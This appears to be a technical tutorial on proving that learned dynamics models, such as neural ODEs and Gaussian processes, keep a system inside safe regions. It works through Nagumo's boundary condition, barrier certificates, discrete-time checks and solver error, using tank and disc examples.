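# Verifying that learned dynamics models stay inside safe regions

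## Learned dynamics models and what it means to keep them safe

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data to predict how a system changes over time. They use such models when the physical equations are missing or unsuitable. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the available equations are often either simplified, and so incomplete, or too complex to use. Many of these systems have limits they must not pass, such as the highest temperature a vessel can withstand or the edge of a road. The safety question is whether a system that starts within its limits can ever leave them.

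### States, trajectories and vector fields

The state x is the list of numbers needed to predict what the system does next. For a heated tank of liquid, the temperature T may be enough. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small car as their running example. Its state has five entries: two coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start.

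In continuous time, the dynamics give the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = f(x). The function f is a vector field, which assigns a velocity to every state, like an arrow drawn at every point of a map. A trajectory follows the arrows. We write f for the true system and f̂ for the model fitted to approximate it.

A tank of liquid sits in a room at 20 °C. Its heater adds 5 °C per minute, and each minute the liquid loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the room. The liquid's temperature T therefore follows dT/dt = 5 − 0.1(T − 20) = 7 − 0.1T. At 40 °C the liquid warms by 3 °C per minute, at 80 °C it cools by 1 °C per minute, and at 70 °C its temperature stays constant.

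In discrete time, the dynamics give the next state instead of a rate. For the same tank, read once a minute, the next temperature is 70 + 0.905(T − 70). This form is common in practice because sensors deliver samples, but it leaves out what happens between readings. Wang and colleagues caution that safety between time steps also needs attention when a physical system is under sampled control.

### Fitting a model to trajectories

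One of the two dominant kinds of model is the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, in which a network with weights θ supplies the right-hand side of dx/dt = f̂(x; θ). *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train one on whole trajectories. An ODE solver, a numerical routine that advances the state in small steps, starts from an initial state and computes the states at the times of the later measurements. A loss L adds up the differences between computed and measured values. Reducing L requires its gradient with respect to θ, and storing every solver step to compute that gradient would take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues instead solve a second differential equation backwards in time for the adjoint a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t), the sensitivity of the loss to the state at time t. The adjoint obeys da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f̂/∂x and receives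 a correction at each measurement. Integrating aᵀ ∂f̂/∂θ over the trajectory gives the gradient.

The solver can stop at any time, so the measurements don't have to be evenly spaced. In one test, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy spirals of 100 points each and kept only 30 points per spiral. A variant of their model that works on an internal state predicted how the spirals continued with a root-mean-square error of 0.16, compared with 0.39 for a recurrent network. Because this error is an average, a low value doesn't rule out a safety violation at a single point.

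Chen and colleagues also point out that a neural ODE has exactly one trajectory from each start if its weights are finite and its activation functions have a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The tank's constant is 0.1, because two temperatures one degree apart have rates that differ by 0.1 °C per minute.

The other main kind is the Gaussian-process model. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review its use, mostly in discrete time. Each data point pairs a state and input, z, with a number y: the next state, less whatever a textbook model already predicts. The engineer starts from a prior, which treats the unknown function as random, with mean zero and with correlations that a kernel fixes. The usual kernel is

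k(z, z′) = λ exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2η).

It encodes the assumption that nearby states behave alike, with √η setting what counts as near and λ how far the function tends to stray from zero. Bayes' rule then yields a normal distribution for the function's value at any new point z*:

mean: k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ Y

variance: k(z*, z*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points, k* holds those between z* and the data, Y holds the observed values, and σ² is the noise variance. The constants λ, η and σ² usually come from maximising the likelihood of the data, a search that can end in a poor local optimum. If the function has several output components, each is usually fitted separately. The time needed for the exact computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so it soon becomes impractical.

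The attraction is the variance. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes PILCO, a method for learning robot controllers from few trials, which uses a Gaussian process because a model is very uncertain early in learning and its errors can mislead the controller. A plain neural ODE gives one velocity per state and no measure of doubt. But the Gaussian-process mean needs careful reading as well. Suppose that a few noisy readings of the tank stop at 65 °C and that √η is 5 °C. The kernel correlation between 65 °C and 80 °C is then exp(−4.5), or about 0.01, so at 80 °C the variance is nearly as large as before any data came in, and the mean has slipped back towards zero. If y is the change in temperature from one reading to the next, the model now predicts a tank that stands still at 80 °C, purely for want of data. (Turning the variance into a bound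 that one can rely on takes constants that are usually unknown, a matter for the later section on model error.)

### The constraint set and forward invariance

Suppose the liquid must stay between 40 °C and 80 °C. The function h(T) = (T − 40)(80 − T) is positive between those temperatures, zero at both, and negative outside them. The constraint set is the set of states the specification allows, those where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0.

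A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states this for a learned model as the condition that if h(x) ≥ 0 at the start, then h(x) ≥ 0 at every later time. This is hard to establish by trial because it must hold for every starting point in the set, with no time limit.

With the heater at 5 °C per minute, the tank's constraint set is forward invariant, since the liquid warms when it is at 40 °C and cools when it is at 80 °C. At 8 °C per minute, the liquid warms towards 100 °C, so the set is no longer forward invariant. The set itself has not changed, because it depends only on what people want. Wang and colleagues' car may be within its track and speed limit but a few centimetres from the edge, heading outwards too fast to turn away. Proofs therefore often concern a smaller set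 inside the constraint set.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

**The learned model's trajectories stay in the set.** This claim concerns only f̂, whose weights are all known, so more measurements of the tank would not help establish it. It needs a proof that covers every relevant state, which good training does not provide. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a neural ODE that has learned to follow a spiral well but runs through an obstacle on its path, even if its training included constraints of that type. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, train neural ODEs with a loss that penalises velocities in the wrong direction, and they point out that even zero loss on finitely many sampled states does not certify the states in between.

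The proof can come from a sound verifier, a procedure that never reports a false property as proved, though it may fail to decide. One example is α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole box of inputs and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It may return "unknown" when the modelled tank does cool at every temperature from 79 °C to 81 °C, but it must not return "true" if the tank fails to cool at even one of them. An undecided run is therefore not evidence of danger. Samari and colleagues make the same point about barrier certificates, which are functions whose properties prove safety. Failing to find one shows nothing about whether the system is safe. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) reports that generic methods for certifying a network after training need heavy computation and scale poorly as the state and the network grow.

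**The real system's trajectories stay in the set.** Calculations on f̂ alone cannot show whether this is true. Suppose the liquid in the tank starts to react above 65 °C, and at the upper limit of 80 °C the reaction adds 1.5 °C per minute. If an engineer fitted a straight line to readings from below 65 °C, the model would predict cooling of 1 °C per minute at 80 °C, but the real liquid would warm by 0.5 °C per minute. The tank would overheat even though the proof about the model is correct.

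To carry the proof over to the real system, one needs an upper bound on the model error, which is the difference between f and f̂ over the region, and a margin larger than that bound. The model's cooling rate at 80 °C leaves a margin of 1 °C per minute, which is enough to cover an error of 0.8 but not one of 1.5. Samari and colleagues consider the mismatch between a fitted model and its system difficult to quantify, and they see notable limitations in current methods for fitting nonlinear systems. They concentrate on methods that skip the model and derive the guarantee directly from recorded data. A finite record does not contain every behaviour, so these methods also need an assumption about what happened between and beyond the measurements.

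**The real system stays in the set under a particular controller.** A controller is a rule u = π(x) that picks an input for each state, so the dynamics become f(x, π(x)). Suppose the tank's heater can warm the liquid by 0 to 8 °C per minute. Stuck at full power, it drives the liquid past 80 °C. With a thermostat that cuts the power above 75 °C, liquid at 80 °C cools by 6 °C per minute, or by 4.5 with the reaction. Wang and colleagues call a set control invariant if, from each of its states, some permitted input signal keeps the system inside. They call it forward invariant with respect to a given controller if that controller keeps the system inside. A control invariant set may therefore not be forward invariant under the controller installed in the plant.

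So the evidence has to include the controller as it actually runs. If the thermostat reads the temperature only every three minutes and finds exactly 75 °C, it leaves the power on, and the liquid reaches 81.5 °C by the next reading, even without the reaction. The error bound must also hold for the states and inputs this controller produces, which may differ from those in the original data.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished neural controller from a vendor and cannot retrain it. They treat the controlled system as one function from the state at one sensing instant to the state at the next, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether this function maps a box of states into itself. Invariant sets are rarely box-shaped, so they first train an invertible network that warps the state space until a box fits. The method found proven invariant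 sets for all 45 of their test systems. Each proof covers only the function given to the verifier, so if the equations of the controlled machine were a fitted model, the proof would apply to that model and not necessarily to the machine.

### Why the edge of the region matters

A continuous trajectory can leave a region only through its boundary. The value of h changes continuously along the trajectory, so it cannot go from positive to negative without passing zero, just as the liquid cannot get from 79 °C to 81 °C without being at 80 °C. A proof for continuous time can therefore focus on showing that no velocity on the boundary points outwards. The next section states this condition precisely.

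The Lie derivative, ∇h(x)·f(x), is the rate of change of h along trajectories. At 80 °C the slope of h is −40 and the tank's velocity is −1, so the Lie derivative is +40. This means h is rising and the liquid is moving back into the permitted range. In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough, because the state can cross it between readings. The slow thermostat took the tank from 75 °C to 81.5 °C without a reading at 80 °C. The discrete-time definition from Wang and colleagues therefore requires every state in the set, including those in the interior, to have its next state in the set.

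Data are often scarcest near the edge of the safe region, because collecting them requires taking the system there. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020) formalizes this problem. The learner keeps a set of candidate dynamics and may start an experiment only from a state that is safe, for a given number of steps, under every candidate consistent with the data so far. Each new trajectory can rule out candidates and so allow experiments from more states. The paper gives an efficient exact method for the narrow case of one-step safety with linear dynamics and flat-sided sets.

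*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) studies exploration by a system that starts in a known safe set. The system carries out a plan only if, under all dynamics still possible, the plan satisfies the constraints and returns the system to a safe set. It aims to learn the dynamics only to a chosen tolerance, and it cannot discover safe behaviour that is reachable only through possibly unsafe actions. Such cautious exploration tends to produce little data near the limits. A simulator can fill in the missing states, but its own accuracy near the limits is then in question. In the tank, the fitted line matches every reading up to 65 °C but is off by 1.5 °C per minute at 80 °C.

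## The condition on the vector field at the boundary

Mitio Nagumo (1942) introduced a test for whether any trajectory can leave a region. It checks velocities only at states on the region's boundary and does not require solving the differential equation. *Local Invariance via Comparison Functions* (Cârjă, Necula and Vrabie, 2004) names five mathematicians who rediscovered the result or a variant of it in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the inventors of barrier certificates seem to have rediscovered it in the 2000s.

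### A smooth boundary

Suppose that h is smooth and that its gradient ∇h(x), the vector of its slopes, is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Suppose also that f has a Lipschitz constant around every state. Then, as Ames and colleagues state the theorem, the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the set, so the inequality in the boundary condition rules out every velocity with an outward component. It allows velocities tangent to the boundary.

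The boundary of the tank's safe region has two points, 40 °C and 80 °C. With the heater at 5 °C per minute, the product is 40 × 3 = 120 at 40 °C and, as before, 40 at 80 °C. Both are positive, so these two calculations are enough to show that the temperature stays in the safe region for all time from any starting temperature inside it. With the heater at 8 °C per minute, the product at 80 °C is −80, so the test fails.

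Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a negative product at one boundary state proves that the set is not forward invariant, whatever the products at the other boundary states. Huang and colleagues also point out that the condition concerns one state at a time and needs no integration, whereas a computed trajectory covers a finite time and may leave the set soon after that time ends.

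### Why the condition is enough

It is easy to show that the condition is necessary. If the product is negative at a boundary state, h is zero and decreasing there, so a trajectory that starts at that state leaves the region immediately.

A strictly positive product is also easy to handle, because h rises as soon as the trajectory touches the boundary. A product of exactly zero is the hard case, because the velocity is then tangent to the boundary and the trajectory might still curve outwards.

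Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025), in *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions*, use a proof that handles this case by tracking a distance. Imagine that the trajectory has got outside. Let δ be its distance from the set and y the nearest point of the set. At y the velocity has no outward part. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the velocity at the actual state differs from the one at y by at most Lδ. The distance therefore cannot grow faster than that:

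dδ/dt ≤ Lδ, and so δ(t) ≤ δ(0)·exp(Lt).

A trajectory that starts in the set has δ(0) = 0, so δ stays at zero, like interest on an empty account.

The theorem guarantees little once something else, such as a gust or a rounding error, has pushed the state out of the set. The same formula shows that the distance from the set may then grow exponentially. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) offers a simple remedy, a strict version of the theorem in which the velocity and all velocities close enough to it must lead into the interior. On a smooth boundary this means ∇h(x)·f(x) > 0, and the set then also remains invariant under small disturbances of the vector field.

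### Corners and several constraints

Most specifications list several limits. Suppose the tank must stay at or below 80 °C and its liquid level must stay at or below 2 metres. The permitted set of temperatures and levels has a corner where the two limits meet, and no single gradient describes the boundary there.

The general theorem uses the tangent cone instead, which, roughly, contains the velocities that point from a state into the set or along its edge. A velocity v belongs to the tangent cone of a set K at x if

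lim inf dist(x + tv, K)/t = 0 as t shrinks to zero from above.

A velocity v is in the tangent cone to K at x if there are arbitrarily short steps from x in the direction v that end at a distance from K that is negligible compared with the length of the step. At an interior point, every velocity is in the cone. Where the boundary is smooth, the cone is the half-space ∇h(x)·v ≥ 0, which recovers the earlier condition. If K is closed (it includes its boundary) and f is continuous with unique solutions, then K is forward invariant if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone at every boundary state x.

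Song (2022), in *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem*, works out the cone for sets with flat sides. Where several constraints hold with equality, the velocity must respect each of them. At 80 °C and 2 metres, neither the temperature nor the level may rise. At 80 °C and 1 metre, the level is free to do as it likes. (Song calls convexity critical to the theorem, but Reynaud and colleagues state it for any closed set.)

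Checking curved constraints one by one can fail. For example, only the origin satisfies both y ≥ x² and y ≤ 0. With h₁ = y − x² and h₂ = −y, the velocity (1, 0) has zero product with both gradients at the origin, so it passes both checks, yet the state leaves the set immediately. The general theorem correctly rejects this velocity because the tangent cone of a single point contains only the zero velocity. Checking the constraints one by one is safe if, at each boundary state, some direction points strictly inwards for all the active constraints at once.

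A second rule in Song's paper is riskier for learned models. It describes a flat-sided, bounded set by its corners and checks the velocity only at those corners. For a linear f this works, because the velocity at a point between corners is the matching mixture of the corner velocities. Song states the rule for nonlinear systems too, and there it fails. On the square with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, let

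dx₁/dt = x₁(0.5 − x₂²), dx₂/dt = −x₂.

At all four corners, both coordinates move towards zero. But at (1, 0), halfway up the right-hand side, x₁ grows at a rate of 0.5 and the state leaves the region. Because a neural network is nonlinear, the condition needs checking along the whole length of each side, not only at the corners.

Corners also cause trouble when a model's equations hold only on a limited domain. Reynaud and colleagues give an example with velocity (1, 0) everywhere, the domain x₂ ≤ x₁², and the set x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0. The set's vertical side lies outside the domain, except for the corner at the origin. Along the bottom side, the velocity is parallel to the edge, so every boundary state in the interior of the domain passes the check. But the trajectory (t, 0) moves along the bottom side and leaves the set through the origin, which the check omits because it lies on the domain's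 boundary.

### The first premise: unique solutions

Nagumo's original theorem guarantees less than the modern versions. According to Cârjă and colleagues, it assumes only that f is continuous, and the boundary condition is then equivalent to each starting point in the set having at least one solution that stays in the set. If solutions are unique, the set is therefore forward invariant. Otherwise, some solutions may leave it.

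The equation dx/dt = √|x| satisfies the boundary condition for the set x ≤ 0, because the velocity at x = 0 is zero. One solution starting at x = 0 stays there forever. But x(t) = t²/4 is also a solution, since its rate of change and √(t²/4) both equal t/2, and it leaves the set immediately. Even a state that starts well inside the set, at x = −1, reaches zero after 2 time units and can then either stay there or leave.

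The slope of the square root grows without limit near zero and is already 50 at x = 0.0001. The function therefore has no Lipschitz constant there, so the distance argument fails.

Whether trajectories stay inside a set can depend on the vector field outside it. Cârjă and colleagues take the half-plane y ≤ 0 with velocity (1, 0) throughout. If the velocity is also (1, 0) above the edge, the half-plane is invariant. If the velocity there is (1, 3y^(2/3)), the field is still continuous, but a trajectory can leave the edge along y = t³. A Lipschitz bound for a model must therefore extend at least slightly beyond the region.

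Unique solutions are sufficient but not necessary. With the second field, the upper half-plane y ≥ 0 is invariant even though its edge states have several solutions, because all these solutions stay in it. Cârjă and colleagues replace uniqueness with a condition on a thin layer outside the set. At distance δ from the set, the velocity may increase the distance at a rate of at most Lδ, or at most some other function of δ under which a distance that starts at zero must stay zero. This condition allows f to be discontinuous.

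Most common networks give unique solutions. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most the norm of the matrix, and ReLU (the function max(0, z)), tanh and sigmoid have slopes of at most 1. The product of the norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For example, three layers with norms 3, 4 and 2 give a constant of 24. Huang and colleagues use this estimate in their image-classification tests. Leaky ReLU, softplus, GELU and SiLU also have bounded slopes. ReLU's kink does not affect uniqueness, which requires the slope to be bounded but not continuous. The mean of a Gaussian process with the usual kernel also gives unique solutions because it is smooth.

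Networks that multiply inputs together, including those with standard attention layers, may have no single constant for all inputs. They do have one on every bounded region, which is enough for a bounded constraint set. The cases to look out for are

- square roots and other fractional powers whose argument can reach zero;
- normalisation layers that divide by a length or standard deviation without adding a small constant;
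- hard switches such as rounding, choosing the largest entry, or an if-then rule.

The thermostat switches the tank's heater off abruptly at 75 °C, so the velocity there jumps from +2.5 to −5.5 °C per minute. The distance argument uses only velocities near the edge, and the jump is 5 °C away from it, so the check at 80 °C is still valid.

### The second premise: a gradient that does not vanish

Let h(x) = −x³ and dx/dt = 1. The constraint set is x ≤ 0, and the state moves right and leaves it through x = 0. Yet the rate of change of h is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the inequality dh/dt ≥ 0 holds there.

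The test was worthless because the chosen function has zero slope at the boundary. If the same set is written using h(x) = −x, the rate at the edge is −1 and the test correctly fails. A tangent cone test would also have caught the problem, since the cone depends only on the set.

Cârjă and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which h is the squared distance to a set. Just after a state leaves the edge of the set, its distance from the set is at most proportional to the elapsed time, so the squared distance is at most proportional to the square of that time. The initial rate of change of h is therefore zero for any vector field, and every system passes the test. An engineer who uses a squared violation, a common training penalty, as h will get this same useless test.

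The premise that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary is easy to overlook. Ames and colleagues remark that an earlier paper on control barrier functions did not state it, although the proof relied on it. The tank satisfies the premise because h(T) = (T − 40)(80 − T) has slopes of 40 and −40 at the two limits. When h is a trained network, its gradient along the boundary needs a separate check.

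### A disc with one narrow weak spot

A two-dimensional example will be useful from here on. The constraint set is the unit disc, h(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂². In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle θ, the model is

dθ/dt = 1, dr/dt = r·a(θ),

a(θ) = −0.1 + 0.3·exp(−((θ − θ₀)/0.01)²),

where θ₀ is a fixed angle and θ − θ₀ stands for the shortest angular distance. The state circles the origin at constant speed. Almost everywhere it also spirals inwards at 10% of its radius per time unit, but near θ₀ a narrow bump reverses the sign.

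Both premises hold. The gradient of h has length 2 on the whole boundary, and the vector field has a Lipschitz constant of about 27, most of which comes from the steep flanks of the bump. On the boundary, where r = 1, the Lie derivative is

∇h·f̂ = −2r·dr/dt = −2a(θ).

The boundary condition therefore requires a(θ) ≤ 0 at every angle. Away from the bump, the Lie derivative is +0.2. At θ₀, a is 0.2 and the Lie derivative is −0.4.

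The field points outwards where 0.3·exp(−((θ − θ₀)/0.01)²) exceeds 0.1. Dividing by 0.3 and taking logarithms gives

((θ − θ₀)/0.01)² < ln 3 ≈ 1.099, or |θ − θ₀| < 0.01·√1.099 ≈ 0.0105.

The strip is twice as wide, about 0.021 radians or 1.2 degrees. A full circle measures 2π radians, so the strip takes up 0.33% of the boundary. The other 99.67% passes with a comfortable margin, and the disc is still not forward invariant. (Such a strip is also easy to miss on a plot, which a later section takes up.)

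The exit is small. Because θ advances at a rate of 1, the logarithm of r changes by the area under a(θ), which is about 0.0025 across the strip. A trajectory that starts on the circle where the strip begins therefore reaches a radius of about 1.0025 and is back in the disc after roughly 0.05 time units. This still violates forward invariance, and even a brief exit may cause an accident if the system is a robot beside a wall or a vessel near its bursting pressure.

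A smaller disc has the same defect, since a(θ) does not depend on r.

### Discrete time: the whole set matters

In discrete time the state can jump over the boundary, as it did with the slowly sampled thermostat.

To prove invariance, one must show that the image of the whole set, meaning the collection of all next states, lies inside the set. Checking only where the boundary states land is not enough. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the rule that sends x to 2 − 3|x|. On the interval from −1 to 1, this rule sends both endpoints to −1, which is in the interval, but it sends the midpoint to 2, which is outside.

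As an exception, checking only the region's edge is enough if the map is continuous and invertible and the region is bounded and has no holes, because the map then sends the edge of the region to the edge of its image. An exact time step of a differential equation is such a map, but a network fitted to pairs of successive states may not be.

Barrier certificates face a further complication. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, study a trained certificate B for a learned discrete-time model f̂. The usual inequality is

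B(f̂(x)) ≥ γB(x) for every x with B(x) ≥ 0,

with a constant γ ≥ 0. It keeps B from turning negative, so the set B(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant. But training offers no control over the shape of that set, which may fall into several separate pieces, some of them beyond the permitted states. For the tank, suppose B is nonnegative from 45 °C to 75 °C and also, by an accident of training, from 85 °C to 90 °C. A jump from 74 °C to 86 °C would satisfy the inequality and break the 80 °C limit. In continuous time the liquid would have to pass through 80 °C, where B is negative.

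Vaisi and colleagues therefore certify one piece C at a time and also require B to be negative at every next state outside C. By the inequality, B ≥ 0 at the next state of any state in C. That next state must be in C, because the added condition would make B negative there if it were outside.

Computing the exact set of next states is hard, so they use a ball that certainly contains it. They pick a state x₀ in C and draw a ball around it with radius

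(L + 1)·(largest distance from x₀ to a state in C) + (largest distance from f̂(x₀) to a state in C),

where L is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of f̂. Their algorithm, which a later section describes, then searches the ball for any state outside C with B ≥ 0.

The ball can be larger than necessary. The tank's one-minute map, 70 + 0.905(T − 70), has a Lipschitz constant of 0.905. With x₀ = 60 °C, the next reading is 60.95 °C and the two largest distances are 15 and 15.95. The radius is about 44.5, so the check covers 15.5 °C to 104.5 °C. This range includes the stray piece at 85 °C, so the verifier, though sound, fails to decide and issues no certificate. Yet no jump can happen, because from anywhere between 45 °C and 75 °C the next reading lies between 47.4 °C and 74.5 °C.

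### Solver steps can break invariance

A neural ODE is a continuous-time model, but a computer runs it in steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, moves the state in a straight line along the current velocity for a step of length s. These steps may leave a set even when the differential equation keeps that set invariant.

Pure rotation shows this most clearly: dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. The exact trajectories are circles, r never changes, and the unit disc is forward invariant with ∇h·f̂ = 0 all along its edge. One Euler step leads from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − s·x₂, x₂ + s·x₁), and the new radius satisfies

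r_new² = (x₁ − s·x₂)² + (x₂ + s·x₁)² = (1 + s²)·r².

With a step size of s = 0.1, the radius grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 63 steps, roughly one lap, a state that started on the edge has reached radius 1.37. Shorter steps slow the drift but never stop it. With s = 0.01, the radius grows by about 3% per lap.

If the field also pulls inward with dr/dt = −0.1r, an Euler step of length s multiplies the radius by √((1 − 0.1s)² + s²), which is at most 1 for every s up to about 0.198. With s = 0.1, the state therefore stays inside the disc. A margin in the boundary condition can thus offset solver error, provided that someone calculates the largest step for which it is sufficient.

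More accurate solvers reduce the problem. On the pure rotation, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with s = 0.1 shrinks the radius by less than one part in a hundred million per step.

A solver error that pushes the state inwards can be more dangerous than one that pushes it outwards, because it can hide a real exit from the safe region. The implicit Euler method uses the velocity at the end of each step instead of the beginning. Suppose the true state spirals outwards with dr/dt = 0.04r, so its radius grows by 0.4% every 0.1 time units. An implicit Euler step of that length shrinks the radius by 0.1%. The computed state therefore never leaves the disc, although every true trajectory that starts away from the centre eventually does. A proof about the solver's steps applies to software that runs exactly those steps, but a claim about the differential equation needs either the boundary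 condition or a bound on the solver's error.

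## Barrier certificates and the part of the safe region that can be kept

When the constraint set fails the boundary condition, as the disc with the weak spot does, a smaller set inside it may still pass. A system that starts in the smaller set then stays within the constraints. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that defines such a set as the states where B(x) ≥ 0. The rate of change of B proves that no trajectory starting in this set can reach an unsafe state.

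### The three original conditions

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, start from a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a region X that contains both. With the sign reversed, so that B is nonnegative on the safe side, their conditions are:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x in X with B(x) = 0.

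A trajectory can reach an unsafe state only by taking B below zero, and the third condition is meant to stop B from falling once it reaches zero. Verification doesn't require computing which states the system can reach. If a disturbance acts on the system, the third condition must hold for every value the disturbance can take.

Suppose the tank's heater runs at 5 °C per minute, the liquid starts between 50 °C and 60 °C, and temperatures above 80 °C are unsafe. The function B(T) = 75 − T meets all three conditions. It is positive at every starting temperature and negative above 80 °C. At 75 °C, where B is zero, the liquid cools by 0.5 °C per minute, so B rises by 0.5 per minute.

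The third condition, as the 2004 paper states it, can hold even when the system reaches an unsafe state, if the gradient of B vanishes where B(x) = 0. In the earlier example, dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = −x³. With initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1, B meets all three conditions, yet the state moves from −1 to 1 in two time units. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, rules this out by requiring ∇B(x)·f(x) > 0 wherever B(x) = 0, so the gradient cannot vanish there. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (2026) points out that cubing a certificate leaves its certified set unchanged but makes its gradient vanish along the set's edge.

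Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a version in which ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 must hold throughout X. This version has no gap, because B can never decrease along a trajectory in X. Its certificates are also easier to compute, because the average of two is again a certificate, so they form a convex set that efficient optimisation methods can search. The boundary-only condition does not guarantee convexity, because the points where the inequality must hold depend on B.

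This requirement rules out many natural candidates. The function B(T) = 75 − T fails because at 50 °C, far from any unsafe temperature, the liquid warms by 2 °C per minute and B falls at the same rate. The function B(T) = 25 − max(0, T − 70)² passes because it is constant up to 70 °C and rises along every trajectory above 70 °C, where the liquid cools.

Both versions cover a trajectory only while it remains in X. This matters for a learned model because the natural choice of X is the region with data. Suppose an engineer takes X to be 45 °C to 65 °C, where the tank's readings lie. Then 75 − T is never zero in X, so the third condition holds trivially, and the liquid warms past 65 °C, where the proof no longer applies. In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) build such a region around simulated trajectories and state that their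 guarantee ends when a trajectory leaves it. A guarantee for all time requires a certified set that lies wholly in the interior of X.

### Letting the state approach the edge

Most recent work uses a different inequality. Write Ḃ for the Lie derivative ∇B(x)·f(x). The requirement is

Ḃ ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case α(B) is a positive constant α times B. Multiplying B by exp(αt) then shows what the inequality achieves:

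d/dt [exp(αt)·B] = exp(αt)·(Ḃ + αB) ≥ 0.

The product never falls, so it stays at or above its starting value B(0), and therefore

B(t) ≥ B(0)·exp(−αt).

If B starts positive, it stays positive. It can still decrease, which is the advantage over the version in which B never falls. A state deep inside the set can move toward the edge quickly, because α·B is large there. The permitted speed falls as B shrinks and reaches zero at the edge, where the inequality becomes the boundary condition.

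For the tank, the permitted limit of 80 °C can now serve as the barrier's boundary. Let B(T) = 80 − T and α = 0.1 per minute. Then Ḃ = 0.1T − 7 and −αB = 0.1T − 8, so the inequality Ḃ ≥ −αB holds at every temperature, with a margin of 1 °C per minute. At 50 °C, for example, B may fall by up to 3 °C per minute and falls by 2.

The derivation uses neither a nonzero gradient nor unique solutions. It also rules out the bad certificate −x³, because near zero its rate, −3x², is far more negative than −α|x|³ for any constant α. If α is instead a function of B, it must not be too steep at zero. With α(B) = 3B^(2/3), whose slope is infinite at B = 0, the inequality holds with equality for all x ≤ 0, but the state still leaves the safe region.

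Ames and colleagues point out that if the inequality also holds outside the set, where B is negative, then Ḃ is positive there and the state moves back towards the set. They also prove that the inequality excludes very little. If a closed and bounded set is forward invariant and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, then h satisfies the inequality on the set for some α.

The function α need not be linear, and the choice of α can determine whether a search finds a certificate. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) treats the never-falling version and the linear version as special cases of one general condition. In one of its examples, a quadratic certificate satisfies the general condition, but no polynomial of degree two or less satisfies the linear one.

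### Discrete time and temporary setbacks

In discrete time, the matching condition is B(f̂(x)) ≥ γB(x), the inequality that Vaisi and colleagues check, now with γ between 0 and 1. Applying it k times gives B(xₖ) ≥ γᵏB(x₀). B can never decrease if γ = 1, while the next state only has to lie in the set if γ = 0. For the tank read once a minute, B = 80 − T becomes 0.905B + 0.95 at the next reading, so γ = 0.905 works. This matches α = 0.1 in continuous time, which lets B fall to exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 of its value each minute.

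Some safe systems move away from the origin before they approach it. For example, the rule that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, x₁/4) halves both coordinates every two steps, but a single step can double the larger one. The point (0, 1) goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.5). With B = 1 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), the first step takes B from 0 to −1, so B is not a barrier certificate.

A k-inductive barrier tolerates this. The idea comes from k-induction, a technique for proving properties of hardware and software, as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) recounts. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use these conditions, here with the sign reversed, for a whole number k and a tolerance ε > 0:

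- B ≥ 0 at every initial state, and B < −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state;
- one step lowers B by at most ε, from any state with B ≥ −(k − 1)ε;
- k steps together do not lower B, from any state with B ≥ 0.

Every k-th state therefore has B ≥ 0. Between those states, B can fall no lower than −(k − 1)ε, which is still above its value at any unsafe state. For k = 1 this is an ordinary barrier. For k = 2 the one-step condition needs checking only where B ≥ 0, so the example passes with ε = 1, provided that every unsafe state has a coordinate with absolute value greater than 2.

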